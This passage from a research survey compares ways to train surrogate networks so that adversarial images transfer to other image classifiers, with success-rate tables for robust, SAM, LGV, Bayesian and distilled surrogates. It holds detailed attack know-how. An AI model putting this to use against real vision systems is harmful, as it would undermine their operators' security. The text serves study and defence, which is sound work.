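The table gives targeted success rates in percent for two loss functions, with the rest of the attack unchanged.

| Loss, training budget | VGG16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
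|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 40.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, 0.1 | 59.4 | 50.8 | 78.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Cross-entropy, 1 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 69.9 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| Logit, 0 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Logit, 0.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Logit, 1 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Adversarially trained surrogates help most against targets that an ordinary surrogate rarely fools. With the logit loss, success against ViT rises from 3.9% to 33.4%, even though the adversarial training budget is too small to provide a meaningful defence. Success against DenseNet-121, which an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate already fools easily, rises by only 6 percentage points.

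The best training budget also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, adversarial examples from the surrogate trained at 1 fooled six of the eight convolutional targets more often than those from the surrogate trained at 0.1. The peak at 0.1 is therefore specific to the logit loss, and an attacker who uses another loss would need to tune the budget again.

All ten surrogates were ResNet-50s because Springer and colleagues used robust ImageNet networks that others had released, as training their own from scratch would have taken too much compute. Their experiment therefore establishes the shape of the curve for only one architecture.

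### Robust and non-robust features

They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as the output of one unit in the network's penultimate layer. A feature is non-robust if small perturbations easily change it. Ordinary networks rely on both robust and non-robust features, while adversarial training removes the features that the inner attack can manipulate.

Suppose that three features separate two classes, and that reversing them takes perturbations with L2 norms of 0.05, 0.5 and 5. An ordinary surrogate may use all three. The attack then mostly reverses the first, the most fragile, which does little harm to a target that never learned it. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 makes that feature useless to the surrogate, so the attack has to change the second, which more networks share. Training with a budget of 1 removes the second feature too. The attack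 then changes only the third, and an ordinary target can still classify the image by the other two.

This explanation assumes that the most fragile features differ most between networks. To test how much networks' features overlap, Springer and colleagues altered one image until the surrogate's penultimate layer responded to it almost as it did to an unrelated image. They then gave the altered image and the unrelated one to another network and measured the cosine similarity of its two responses, which is 1 when the response vectors point in the same direction. Each value in the table is an average over 9,900 pairs, and the columns give the surrogate's training budget.

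| Tested network | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| ViT | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The similarity rises and falls roughly with the attack's success. Only the changes along a row are very informative, because some networks respond similarly even to unrelated images. CLIP's values start high and change little, so they are weaker evidence of shared features than Springer and colleagues suggest.

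On CIFAR-10 the effects were smaller, and the similarity peaked at training budgets of 0.03 to 0.05. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so the same L2 budget allows seven times as much change per value as on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 peak therefore corresponds to an ImageNet budget of about 0.2 to 0.35, close to where the ImageNet similarities are highest. By a budget of 1, the similarity on CIFAR-10 had fallen below the ordinary surrogate's for every tested network.

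The test shows that perturbations from slightly robust surrogates disturb other networks' features in a similar way, as well as their final predictions. It does not identify which features are fragile or shared. The pattern could also arise because adversarial training makes the surrogate's gradients smoother.

### How much of RFA's gain comes from the weights

Wang, Mo and colleagues include an attack called RFA, based on this work, in their extended study of SGM. The table gives untargeted success rates (%) with a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 16/255.

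| Target | PGD | PGD + SGM | RFA | RFA + SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 45.0 | 58.7 | 87.7 | 93.5 |
| SENet-154 | 17.8 | 37.9 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Inception-v4 | 13.7 | 27.0 | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| TNT-S | 13.3 | 23.9 | 62.8 | 76.2 |
| ConViT-B | 2.8 | 7.9 | 36.8 | 51.4 |

Against the transformer ConViT-B, RFA succeeds 13 times as often as PGD, a difference of 34 points. The original RFA attack differs from PGD in its weights and also in using the logit loss, momentum, diverse inputs and gradient smoothing. Wang, Mo and colleagues kept each attack's original settings, so the difference in success may include the benefit of all these changes. The RFA paper they cite supplies robust weights at several training budgets, and the choice among them would also affect the result.

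Other evidence suggests that the weights account for most of the improvement. In the targeted experiments with cross-entropy, changing only the training budget from 0 to 1 raised success against ViT from 0.8% to 29.9%. Three elaborate attacks that used the ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, based on gradient sampling, image transformations and intermediate features, fooled ConViT-B at most 10.8% of the time. But two of those three did slightly better than RFA against VGG16. Robust weights are therefore most useful against targets that differ strongly from the surrogate.

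The further rise from 36.8% to 51.4% is easier to attribute to SGM, because both results use RFA and SGM is the only change. SGM adds 14.6 points to RFA and 5.1 points to PGD, so a better-trained surrogate still benefits from a changed backward rule.

The gain varies between surrogates. With ViT-B as the surrogate, RFA fooled ConViT-B on 57.6% of images, compared with 17.1% for PGD. With Inception-v3, the rates were only 3.9% and 2.1%. The original work used only ResNet-50, so the other two surrogates needed different robust weights. How those networks were trained may explain the variation as much as their architecture does. Attacking ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and Inception-v3 together raised RFA's success against ConViT-B only to 39.6%.

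### Two large comparisons with opposite results

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet, with perturbations capped at 2/255 per pixel value. They used free adversarial training, which takes less computation because each backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation. They chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, and used an adversarially trained and an ordinary version of each. They then altered 2,000 images, with a cap of 16/255, using a momentum attack that averages gradients over darker copies of each image.

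The next table shows the targets' accuracy in percent, averaged over all pairs. Lower accuracy after the attack means stronger transfer.

| Surrogate → target | Before attack | After attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 78.3 | 32.9 | 45.4 |
| Robust → ordinary | 78.3 | 26.6 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary → robust | 64.3 | 48.1 | 16.2 |
| Robust → robust | 64.3 | 13.2 | 51.2 |

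Awad and colleagues conclude that robust models are better surrogates against both ordinary and robust targets. Against ordinary targets, the advantage is modest but appears in 27 of the 32 pairs. Most of the exceptions involve related architectures, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. They also describe attacks between robust models as the strongest, but robust targets start with lower accuracy, and the two rows for robust surrogates show almost the same drop in accuracy.

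A cap of 2/255 is low for a defence, but changing every value by that much gives an L2 norm of about 3, which is 30 times the budget that worked best with the logit loss in the ResNet-50 experiment. In that experiment, much of the benefit against ordinary convolutional targets had gone by a budget of about 3. This may be why robust training improves the drop against ordinary targets by only 6 points here. A surrogate trained with a much smaller cap might have done better.

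In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks on 181 networks and found the opposite for ordinary targets. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of defences ranked by accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a strong attack with full access to the network. For each dataset, they used the least robust, the median and the most robust defended models as surrogates. The table shows the average rise in the targets' error rate, in percentage points.

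| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, ordinary targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, ordinary targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Least robust | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Median | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Most robust | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

The attack budget probably explains much of the conflict. Fenaux and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, the budgets at which RobustBench tests its defences. An attacker can find few perturbations of that size that fool a network built to resist them. Awad and colleagues attacked at eight times their training budget, enough to overcome the surrogate's defence. The surrogates also differ, because RobustBench contains defences of many designs, while Awad and colleagues trained every architecture in nearly the same way.

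The results for LGV, one of the nine attacks, support the view that too much robustness is the problem. Before attacking, LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, without adversarial examples. With the median defended surrogate on CIFAR-10, LGV caused an error rate of 91.9% on ordinary targets, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 30%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes some of the surrogate's robustness.

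### The missing correlation

Fenaux and colleagues also asked whether a more robust surrogate transfers better to defended targets. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, divided the list into ten equal groups and picked one model at random from each. They used these ten to attack all the other defended CIFAR-10 models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and they concluded that robustness is not a significant factor.

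This is weak evidence that there is no effect. With ten surrogates, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A measured value of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. Having nine results does not make up for the small sample, because every attack used the same ten surrogates. The surrogates also differ in architecture and training.

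A linear correlation can also miss a peak. If five surrogates of rising robustness succeeded on 10%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 10% of images, robustness would fully determine success, but the correlation would be zero. The sample is also poorly suited to showing such a peak, because models that defend well at 8/255 mostly lie past it. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.7, far above the 0.03 to 0.05 where Springer and colleagues found the highest similarity.

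The peak also appeared in attacks on ordinary targets, whereas the decile experiment attacked only defended ones. The decile result is compatible with transfer rising with robustness at low levels and flattening among strongly robust surrogates.

### Matching the surrogate to the target

A slightly robust surrogate is not enough when the target is adversarially trained. Springer and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks trained with an L2 budget of 3. Targeted examples from ordinary surrogates did not transfer to these networks, even though the perturbations were much larger than those used in training. Success increased substantially as the surrogate was made more robust, well past the level of robustness that was best for ordinary convolutional targets.

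RFA fits this pattern. In tests by Wang, Mo and colleagues, it succeeded on 21.7% of images against one adversarially trained network, barely more than plain PGD's 21.3%, although it had multiplied the success rate against ConViT-B. One would expect such a small gain if RFA's surrogate was only slightly robust.

*RobustBlack* (2024) found a similar dependence across a range of black-box attacks. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the attacks' success rates were on average 35.2 percentage points higher with ordinary surrogates than with robust ones. The ghost network attack, for instance, succeeded 49.4% of the time with ordinary surrogates and 18.0% with robust ones. Against robust targets, success rates were on average 6.4 points higher with robust surrogates.

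Adversarial examples can transfer poorly between ordinary and robust models even when the two share an architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used PGD at 4/255 to make examples on an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, then tested each set on the other network, counting only images that all the compared models had classified correctly. Examples from the ordinary network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and examples from the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. The attack fooled the robust network itself on only 32.2% of images, so most of the examples behind the 5.6% figure had not fooled even the network they were made on.

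At 16/255, PGD on a robust Swin-B transformer fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, while PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks only 6.2% of the time. The two surrogates differ in architecture as well as training. The robust surrogate's four targets also include an ordinary Swin-B, but without it the average is still 72.8%.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues caution that success at this budget may come partly from damage to the picture's content, which would confuse any network. Such damage is harder to accept as an explanation for the targeted results on slightly robust surrogates, because it would rarely make a network choose one particular class out of 1,000.

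An attacker who does not know how the target was trained has to weigh the two possibilities. On ImageNet at 4/255, Fenaux and colleagues measured these average error rates for VNI-FGSM, an attack that builds on momentum:

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Median defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If q is the probability that the target is defended, the defended surrogate is the better choice when

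36.4q + 34.8(1 − q) > 30.0q + 58.2(1 − q)

This holds when q is above about 0.78, or 0.80 using the CIFAR-10 figures. The ordinary surrogate is therefore the better choice for the attacker unless a defence is very likely, because a wrong guess loses 23 points against an ordinary target and only 6 against a defended one. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that defenders can gain by keeping their choice secret, though the gain in the paper's calculations is at most about one percentage point.

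## Training surrogates for flatness and softer predictions

Besides using adversarial training, an attacker can train a better surrogate by stopping ordinary training early, steering the weights towards a flat region of the loss, or replacing the labels with another network's predictions. These methods all exploit the finding that the most accurate image classifier is often not the best network for making adversarial examples.

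### Stopping before the end

In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch, and used the saved versions to attack other networks at a budget of 0.05 (12.75 out of 255). The version with the lowest validation loss, which most people would keep, came from one of the last epochs, but much earlier versions were better surrogates. GoogLeNet correctly classified 26.6% of the adversarial examples made on a fully trained ResNet-18 and 5.6% of those made on the best earlier version.

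The effect also appeared on ImageNet, though not for every surrogate. Undertraining a DenseNet-121 surrogate lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy on the adversarial examples from 30.7% to 18.2%, but undertraining MobileNetV2 made almost no difference. Undertraining also didn't help when the surrogate and target were both adversarially trained.

These figures use the epoch that worked best on the targets, which an attacker can't observe. However, for every attack except one, the same epoch was best for all targets, so an attacker could find it by testing on a second network of their own.

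### Do networks learn robust features first?

A common explanation is that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later, so early stopping leaves a surrogate that relies mostly on robust features. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested this with altered versions of CIFAR-10 from earlier research. The features that predict the class are mostly robust in one version and mostly non-robust in the others.

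They trained one ResNet-50 on the robust version and another on a non-robust version, then used each to attack ten ordinary networks. Both surrogates transferred best somewhere between epochs 50 and 100 and then declined, as did one trained on the original pictures. This counts against the explanation, which predicts that the surrogate with non-robust features should transfer better as it learns more of them.

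They also ran the reverse test, using an ordinary surrogate to attack four networks trained on the altered data. The same surrogate epoch worked best against all four, whether the target used robust or non-robust features. Early stopping therefore doesn't seem to trade one kind of feature for the other.

The evidence is strong against a simple two-stage account, but it is consistent with a graded one. Features vary in how robust they are, so a network trained on non-robust features could still learn the less fragile ones first. Transfer would then peak early on both kinds of data, as it did.

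### Learning-rate cuts and sharpness

Gubri and colleagues instead connect early stopping to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Their CIFAR-10 schedule divided the rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and every target was easiest to fool with examples made on a surrogate saved between epochs 51 and 55. When they cut the rate only once, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, the peak in transfer moved with the cut, although it was smaller for the cut at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate there was no peak. Examples made on the linearized VGG-19 in the LinBP experiments also transferred best just after a learning-rate cut.

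They then measured the sharpness of the training loss using its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the sharpest direction, and its trace gives the total over all directions. Both dropped abruptly at each cut, just as transfer rose. As training continued, sharpness slowly increased and transfer fell.

Gubri and colleagues picture the loss as a valley. Large updates bounce the weights from side to side, and smaller ones let them sink towards the floor. Further training then takes them into deep, narrow holes, where the network's features are too specific for its adversarial examples to fool other networks. Sharpness and transferability change at the same time. This doesn't prove that sharpness is the cause, but it suggested training surrogates to avoid such holes.

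### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Each update has two steps. The first moves the weights w a distance ρ in the direction that raises the training loss L fastest:

e = ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖₂

The second computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones:

w_new = w − α · ∇L(w + e)

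where α is the learning rate, and the usual weight decay is left out. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training with the weights in place of the pixels.

The radius ρ determines how much sharpness matters. Suppose a single weight has two minima. At a distance d from the minimum, the loss is 25d² for the first and 0.1 + 0.5d² for the second. Ordinary training favors the first because its minimum loss is lower. With ρ = 0.05, the highest losses within that radius are 0.063 for the first and 0.101 for the second, so SAM also favors the first. With ρ = 0.3, they are 2.25 and 0.145, so SAM strongly favors the second, which is flatter.

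Gubri and colleagues tested seven optimizers that reduce sharpness: SAM, five variants of it, and stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages weights saved late in training. All seven produced better surrogates than full ordinary training. SAM and its variants improved further with a larger ρ than usual. The best value for SAM was 0.3, compared with 0.05 in the original method.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten targets, for ResNet-50 surrogates at a budget of 4/255. AGSAM combines two refinements of SAM, and LookSAM computes SAM's extra gradient only once every five updates. All three SAM rows use the larger ρ.

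| Training method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 17.8 | 56.1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0 | 70.2 |
| SWA | 20.8 | 60.3 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7 | 62.5 |
| SAM | 48.8 | 85.5 |
| AGSAM | 53.1 | 85.7 |
| LookSAM | 34.9 | 77.5 |

Early stopping helps a lot on CIFAR-10 but adds only two points on ImageNet. SAM does well on both. On ImageNet it comes close to the slightly robust surrogates of Springer and colleagues, although it doesn't alter the training images.

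Higher accuracy can't explain why SAM improves transfer. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with the larger ρ classified 67.9% of images correctly, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training and 70.3% with SAM's usual ρ. Not every kind of regularization helps, since stronger weight decay made transfer worse.

The benefit of SAM also overlaps with that of some changes to the attack. On ImageNet, SGM adds 11.5 points with the ordinary ResNet-50 but less than 3 with the one trained with SAM, and ghost networks add 10 points with the ordinary surrogate but 4 with the SAM surrogate. Momentum adds 9 points with the ordinary surrogate and 11 with the SAM surrogate, so it seems to address a different problem from SAM.

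### Collecting weights along a path

An attacker who already has a trained network can also use many nearby weight settings instead of looking for a single flat one. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, short for "large geometric vicinity", do this in two stages:

1. Resume ordinary training with a high, constant learning rate, half the original starting rate in their experiments, and save the weights four times per epoch.
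2. Shuffle the saved weights, and use one of them for each step of I-FGSM, starting again from the first if they run out.

The high learning rate pushes the network out of its original minimum and keeps it moving over a wide area. Each attack step still needs only one gradient, so the attack takes about as long as before.

The table gives success rates in percent for ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 target is a separately trained copy. "Noise" means that the attacker adds an independent random number to each weight. The last row combines SGM, diverse inputs and momentum on the original network.

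| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Original with noise | 60.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| Average of the LGV weights | 84.9 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| Average with noise | 90.2 | 49.9 | 47.4 | 13.5 |
| LGV | 95.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 25.3 |
| Original with three other methods | 80.9 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 23.6 |

The average of the saved weights is a much better surrogate than the original network. It is also much flatter, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 30 instead of 558. But this single surrogate performs much worse than LGV. Adding random noise to its weights closes only part of the gap, so the directions in which the saved weights differ also matter.

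These directions are partly reusable across networks. Gubri and colleagues ran LGV on a second, independently trained ResNet-50 and added its deviations from its average to the first network's average. This beat adding random noise by 8.6 points on average, but adding the first network's own deviations did 7.5 points better than that.

LGV works better with diverse inputs and momentum, which together raise its success rate against Inception-v3 to 45.4%. Adding ghost networks slightly lowers LGV's success rate on every target. Adding SGM lowers it against the ResNets and DenseNet-201 but raises it against VGG19 and two Inception networks. Gubri and colleagues suggest that both methods are poor substitutes for sampling nearby weights. This is consistent with the ghost network results, but it doesn't explain why SGM still helps against networks that differ more from the surrogate.

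### Bayesian surrogates

LGV uses a fixed collection of weights, whereas a Bayesian surrogate describes its weights with a probability distribution, from which an attacker can draw any number of new sets. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues, who include all three inventors of LinBP, draw new weights from such a distribution at each attack step and raise the average loss of the resulting networks.

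The simplest distribution is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights ŵ:

w = ŵ + σ · n

where n is a list of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the amount of noise. This version needs no training at all.

Fine-tuning can then make the whole neighbourhood more accurate. Li and colleagues approximate the worst weights in the neighbourhood by a step of length λ along the normalized loss gradient, as SAM does, and train on

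∇L + H · λ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

where H is the Hessian. This is the first-order approximation of SAM's gradient, with λ in the place of ρ, so the Bayesian argument leads to almost the same training rule. On ImageNet they use λ = 1, an even larger radius than the 0.3 that worked best for SAM.

The final version uses SWAG, which replaces ŵ with the average of weights saved during fine-tuning and estimates how much each weight should vary from those same saved weights. The attacker also adds a little noise with the same variance for every weight.

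The table gives success rates in percent for I-FGSM from ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Surrogate | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 15.6 | 35.6 |
| Ordinary with LinBP | 72.0 | 30.0 | 63.7 |
| Gaussian noise, no training | 66.7 | 31.0 | 63.5 |
| LGV | 89.0 | 45.8 | 88.2 |
| Gaussian noise, fine-tuned | 93.5 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
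| SWAG and noise, fine-tuned | 97.7 | 73.2 | 98.1 |

Noise alone does about as well as LinBP, but it helped much less in the LGV experiments, where Gubri and colleagues found that only a narrow range of noise levels works. Fine-tuning adds much more, and SWAG helps most against Inception-v3, the hardest of the three targets.

The full method averaged 91.3% over ten targets, compared with 72.3% for LGV. Adding LinBP raised its average only to 92.1%. The attack may take longer, though, because averaging several draws at a step requires a gradient for each.

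Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps partly by improving the worst networks in the distribution. On CIFAR-10, the least accurate of 100 sampled networks classified 90.6% of test images correctly before fine-tuning and 91.9% afterwards. By comparison, the changes that make ghost networks more varied also make them less accurate.

The method doesn't defeat conventional adversarial training. Its attacks succeeded 11.0% of the time against one adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 9.3% for attacks from the ordinary surrogate. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) extends the approach by varying the input image as well as the weights.

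### Learning from another network's predictions

An ordinary, or hard, label gives one class a probability of 1 and all the others 0. A network can match it exactly only by scoring the correct class infinitely higher than the rest. But a picture of a papillon also resembles other small dogs and may show a cushion or a car. Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, argue that hard labels keep a surrogate from fully learning these resemblances. They train "dark" surrogates on soft labels, the probabilities that a trained teacher network assigns to all the classes.

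Softer predictions could improve the attack through the last factor of the gradient, the predicted probabilities minus the correct label. Suppose a surrogate gives a papillon picture 80% for papillon, 16% for chihuahua and 4% for Maltese dog. An untargeted attack then pushes the chihuahua score up four times as strongly as the Maltese score. A surrogate that gives papillon 99.99% still divides the remaining 0.01% among the other classes, but the hard labels it was trained on didn't specify the proportions. If soft labels make these proportions more like the target network's, both networks should be vulnerable to a push towards the same wrong class.

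A teacher's soft labels are often still too close to hard labels, as on CIFAR-10, where the teacher is very confident about its training images. Yang and colleagues therefore use CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and label the resulting images with the teacher's predictions. With FGSM at 16/255, adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled DenseNet-121 on 73.0% of images. Training the surrogate on soft labels raised this only to 74.1%, but adding CutMix raised it to 90.7%.

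The teacher's labels are essential. CutMix normally splits a mixed image's label between the two original classes in proportion to the area each occupies. On ImageNet, training ResNet-18 this way lowered its success as a surrogate against Inception-v3 from 81.7% to 74.0%. Using the teacher's labels for such mixed images instead raised the rate to 92.4%. These attacks already combined momentum, diverse inputs and two other improvements. In a separate test without mixing, success also fell as Yang and colleagues blended more of the hard label into the soft one.

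The teacher can have a different architecture from the surrogate. Adversarial examples made on a dark DenseNet-121 fooled Inception-v3 on 92.6% of images when the teacher was another DenseNet-121, and on 97.8% when it was ResNet-18. DenseNet-121 was the deepest of the three teachers tested but never the best, so a teacher can't be chosen by depth alone.

A surrogate can also benefit from learning from a slightly robust teacher. Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained with an L2 budget of 0.1 to teach an ordinary ResNet-18. Targeted attacks built on the student succeeded against Inception-v3 63.1% of the time, compared with 46.2% for those built on the teacher. The approach also helped in face verification, where it raised the success rate from 77.4% to 90.3% for attacks that make the ArcFace model reject two photos of the same person.

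### Model alignment

Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, use soft labels to fine-tune an existing surrogate instead of training a new one. They reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions and those of a "witness", an independently trained network. They expect features that two networks share to be more likely to matter to a third. With several witnesses, they reduce the average divergence.

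On ImageNet, adversarial examples from the aligned surrogates transferred better with a wide range of attacks. The witness can be much smaller than the surrogate. Ma and colleagues aligned a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 and measured the length of the ResNet-50's input gradient on 1,000 images. Alignment reduced it from 0.056 to 0.032 on clean images and from 0.453 to 0.171 on images altered by PGD. Aligning ViT-B/16 with a small transformer shortened its gradients even more.

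They also show that the loss is flatter around the aligned network's adversarial examples, but they chose the image for this plot because the attack on it transferred only after alignment. The gradient lengths are better evidence because they cover many images. These measurements show that alignment makes the surrogate smoother, but not whether the better transfer comes from smoothness or from agreement with the witness.

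### Matching the gradient of the data

*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* introduces the Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA), which trains surrogates using the gradient of the data density. *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* had used this gradient to score surrogates. Let q(y|x) be the surrogate's predicted probability of the correct class, and let p(x|y) be the same class density as in AAI. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate to reduce the average squared distance between the gradients of log q(y|x) and log p(x|y). Changing an image to raise the surrogate's loss should then also move it away from typical members of its class.

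As with AAI, integration by parts removes the unknown density. Apart from a constant, the squared distance equals

E[ ‖∇ₓ log q(y|x)‖² + 2 · tr(∇ₓ² log q(y|x)) ]

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel value, and one random vector per image is enough to estimate it roughly. The paper adds this expression, multiplied by 6, to the ordinary classification loss.

A one-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose the images of a class follow a Gaussian with mean m and a standard deviation of 1, so the gradient of log p is m − x. If the surrogate's gradient is a · (m − x), the first term averages a² and the second is −2a. Their sum is smallest at a = 1, where the two gradients match, even though the calculation never used the gradient of the density.

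Real networks depart from this ideal. In ResNet-50, the estimate misses the jumps at the ReLUs, as it would for AAI. The two parts of the training loss also conflict. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier's gradient equals the gradient of log p(x|y) minus the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the overall image density, so training the surrogate to match only the first term pulls it away from ideal classification.

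The reported gains are nevertheless very large. With ten PGD steps at 16/255, fine-tuning the ResNet-50 surrogate raised the attack's success rate from 17.6% to 92.6% against Inception-ResNet-v2, and from 3.8% to 58.5% against ViT-B/16. SGM reached 42.9% and 18.8% against the same models. On a test for unusual inputs, DRA's images also scored as further from the training distribution than PGD's, as intended. But the first term of the expression penalizes large gradients, much as slight adversarial training does, so some of the improvement may come from a smoother surrogate and not from the match with the data.

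DRA's gains were far smaller in later tests. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026), DRA fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 on 20.3% of images, compared with 13.6% for ordinary PGD. The smaller gains could be due to a smaller perturbation budget or other differences in the setup.

### Adapting the weights during the attack

The 2026 paper's own method, BMAT, also changes the surrogate's weights, but only while it attacks a batch of images. For several steps, it updates the perturbation to raise the loss and the weights to lower it, which is a brief form of adversarial training on the images under attack. It uses the result to improve the perturbation's starting point, restores the original weights and repeats the process. The fast version then runs an ordinary attack from the learned starting point, while the full version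 keeps adapting the weights during this final attack.

With ResNet-50 and no second network, the base attack averaged 39.5% success over ten targets. Fast BMAT reached 46.5% and full BMAT 49.3%, so most of the gain remains when the final attack uses the original weights. In a test on image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, adapting the weights helped against transformers but slightly weakened the attack on convolutional targets. When Liu and colleagues applied BMAT to a surrogate fine-tuned with DRA, success against Inception-ResNet-v2 rose by only 1.5 points.

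### What the training costs

In the experiments on early stopping and SAM, ordinary ImageNet training takes 90 epochs. The table lists what each method needs before the attack begins.

| Method | What the attacker starts with | Training on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Untrained network | 0.77 of an ordinary run |
| SAM or AGSAM | Untrained network | Equivalent of 2 ordinary runs |
| LookSAM | Untrained network | Equivalent of 1.23 ordinary runs |
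| Dark surrogate | Untrained network and a teacher | About 1 ordinary run |
| LGV | Trained network | 5 to 10 epochs |
| Bayesian, noise only | Trained network | None |
| Bayesian, fine-tuned | Trained network | 10 epochs, two gradients per update |
| Model alignment | Trained network and a witness | 1 epoch for each of three learning rates |
| DRA | Trained network | 20 epochs, or 160 hours on one V100 GPU |
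| BMAT | Trained network | None |

BMAT slows down every attack, taking about 1.5 seconds per image compared with 0.35 for its base attack. The other extra computation is needed only once per surrogate.

For someone who can download a trained network, LGV gives better transfer than SAM with less computation. Training with SAM takes as much computation as 180 ordinary epochs, and its average success rate was 48.8% in Gubri and colleagues' own tests at a perturbation limit of 4/255. In the same tests, LGV reached 53.5% from an ordinary ResNet-50 with at most ten extra epochs. SGM, which needs no training, reached 29.3% on the same network.

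## Which properties of a surrogate predict transfer

An attacker choosing among surrogates would like to know in advance which one will transfer best. Researchers have linked transfer to many properties, from a surrogate's accuracy to the curvature of its loss. Much of the evidence is a correlation between the property and the success rate across a set of surrogates. Experiments that change one property are more convincing, although they usually change others too.

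### The angle between two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure transfer by the target's loss on the altered image. Let ĝ be the surrogate's gradient at the original image and g the target's. An attacker who moves the image a distance r along ĝ makes the change δ = r · ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

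δᵀg = r · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is at most 1, so the rise is at most r · ‖g‖₂, which is what an attacker with the target's own gradient would achieve. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out.

In the two-pixel network, the ordinary gradient at (1, 1) was (3, 1), and SGM with γ = 0.2 gave (1.4, −0.6). If the target's gradient is (1, −1), its cosine is 0.45 with the ordinary gradient and 0.93 with the SGM gradient, so SGM doubles the rise in the target's loss. If the target's gradient is (2, 2), the cosines are 0.89 and 0.37, so SGM makes the attack weaker.

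Most of the attacks described so far limit the change to each pixel and use only the signs of the surrogate's gradient ĝ. To first order, the target's loss then rises by ε · Σ sign(ĝᵢ) · gᵢ, where g is the target's gradient. Pixels where the two gradients agree in sign increase the loss, and the others reduce it. The cosine between the gradients is only a rough guide to this sum.

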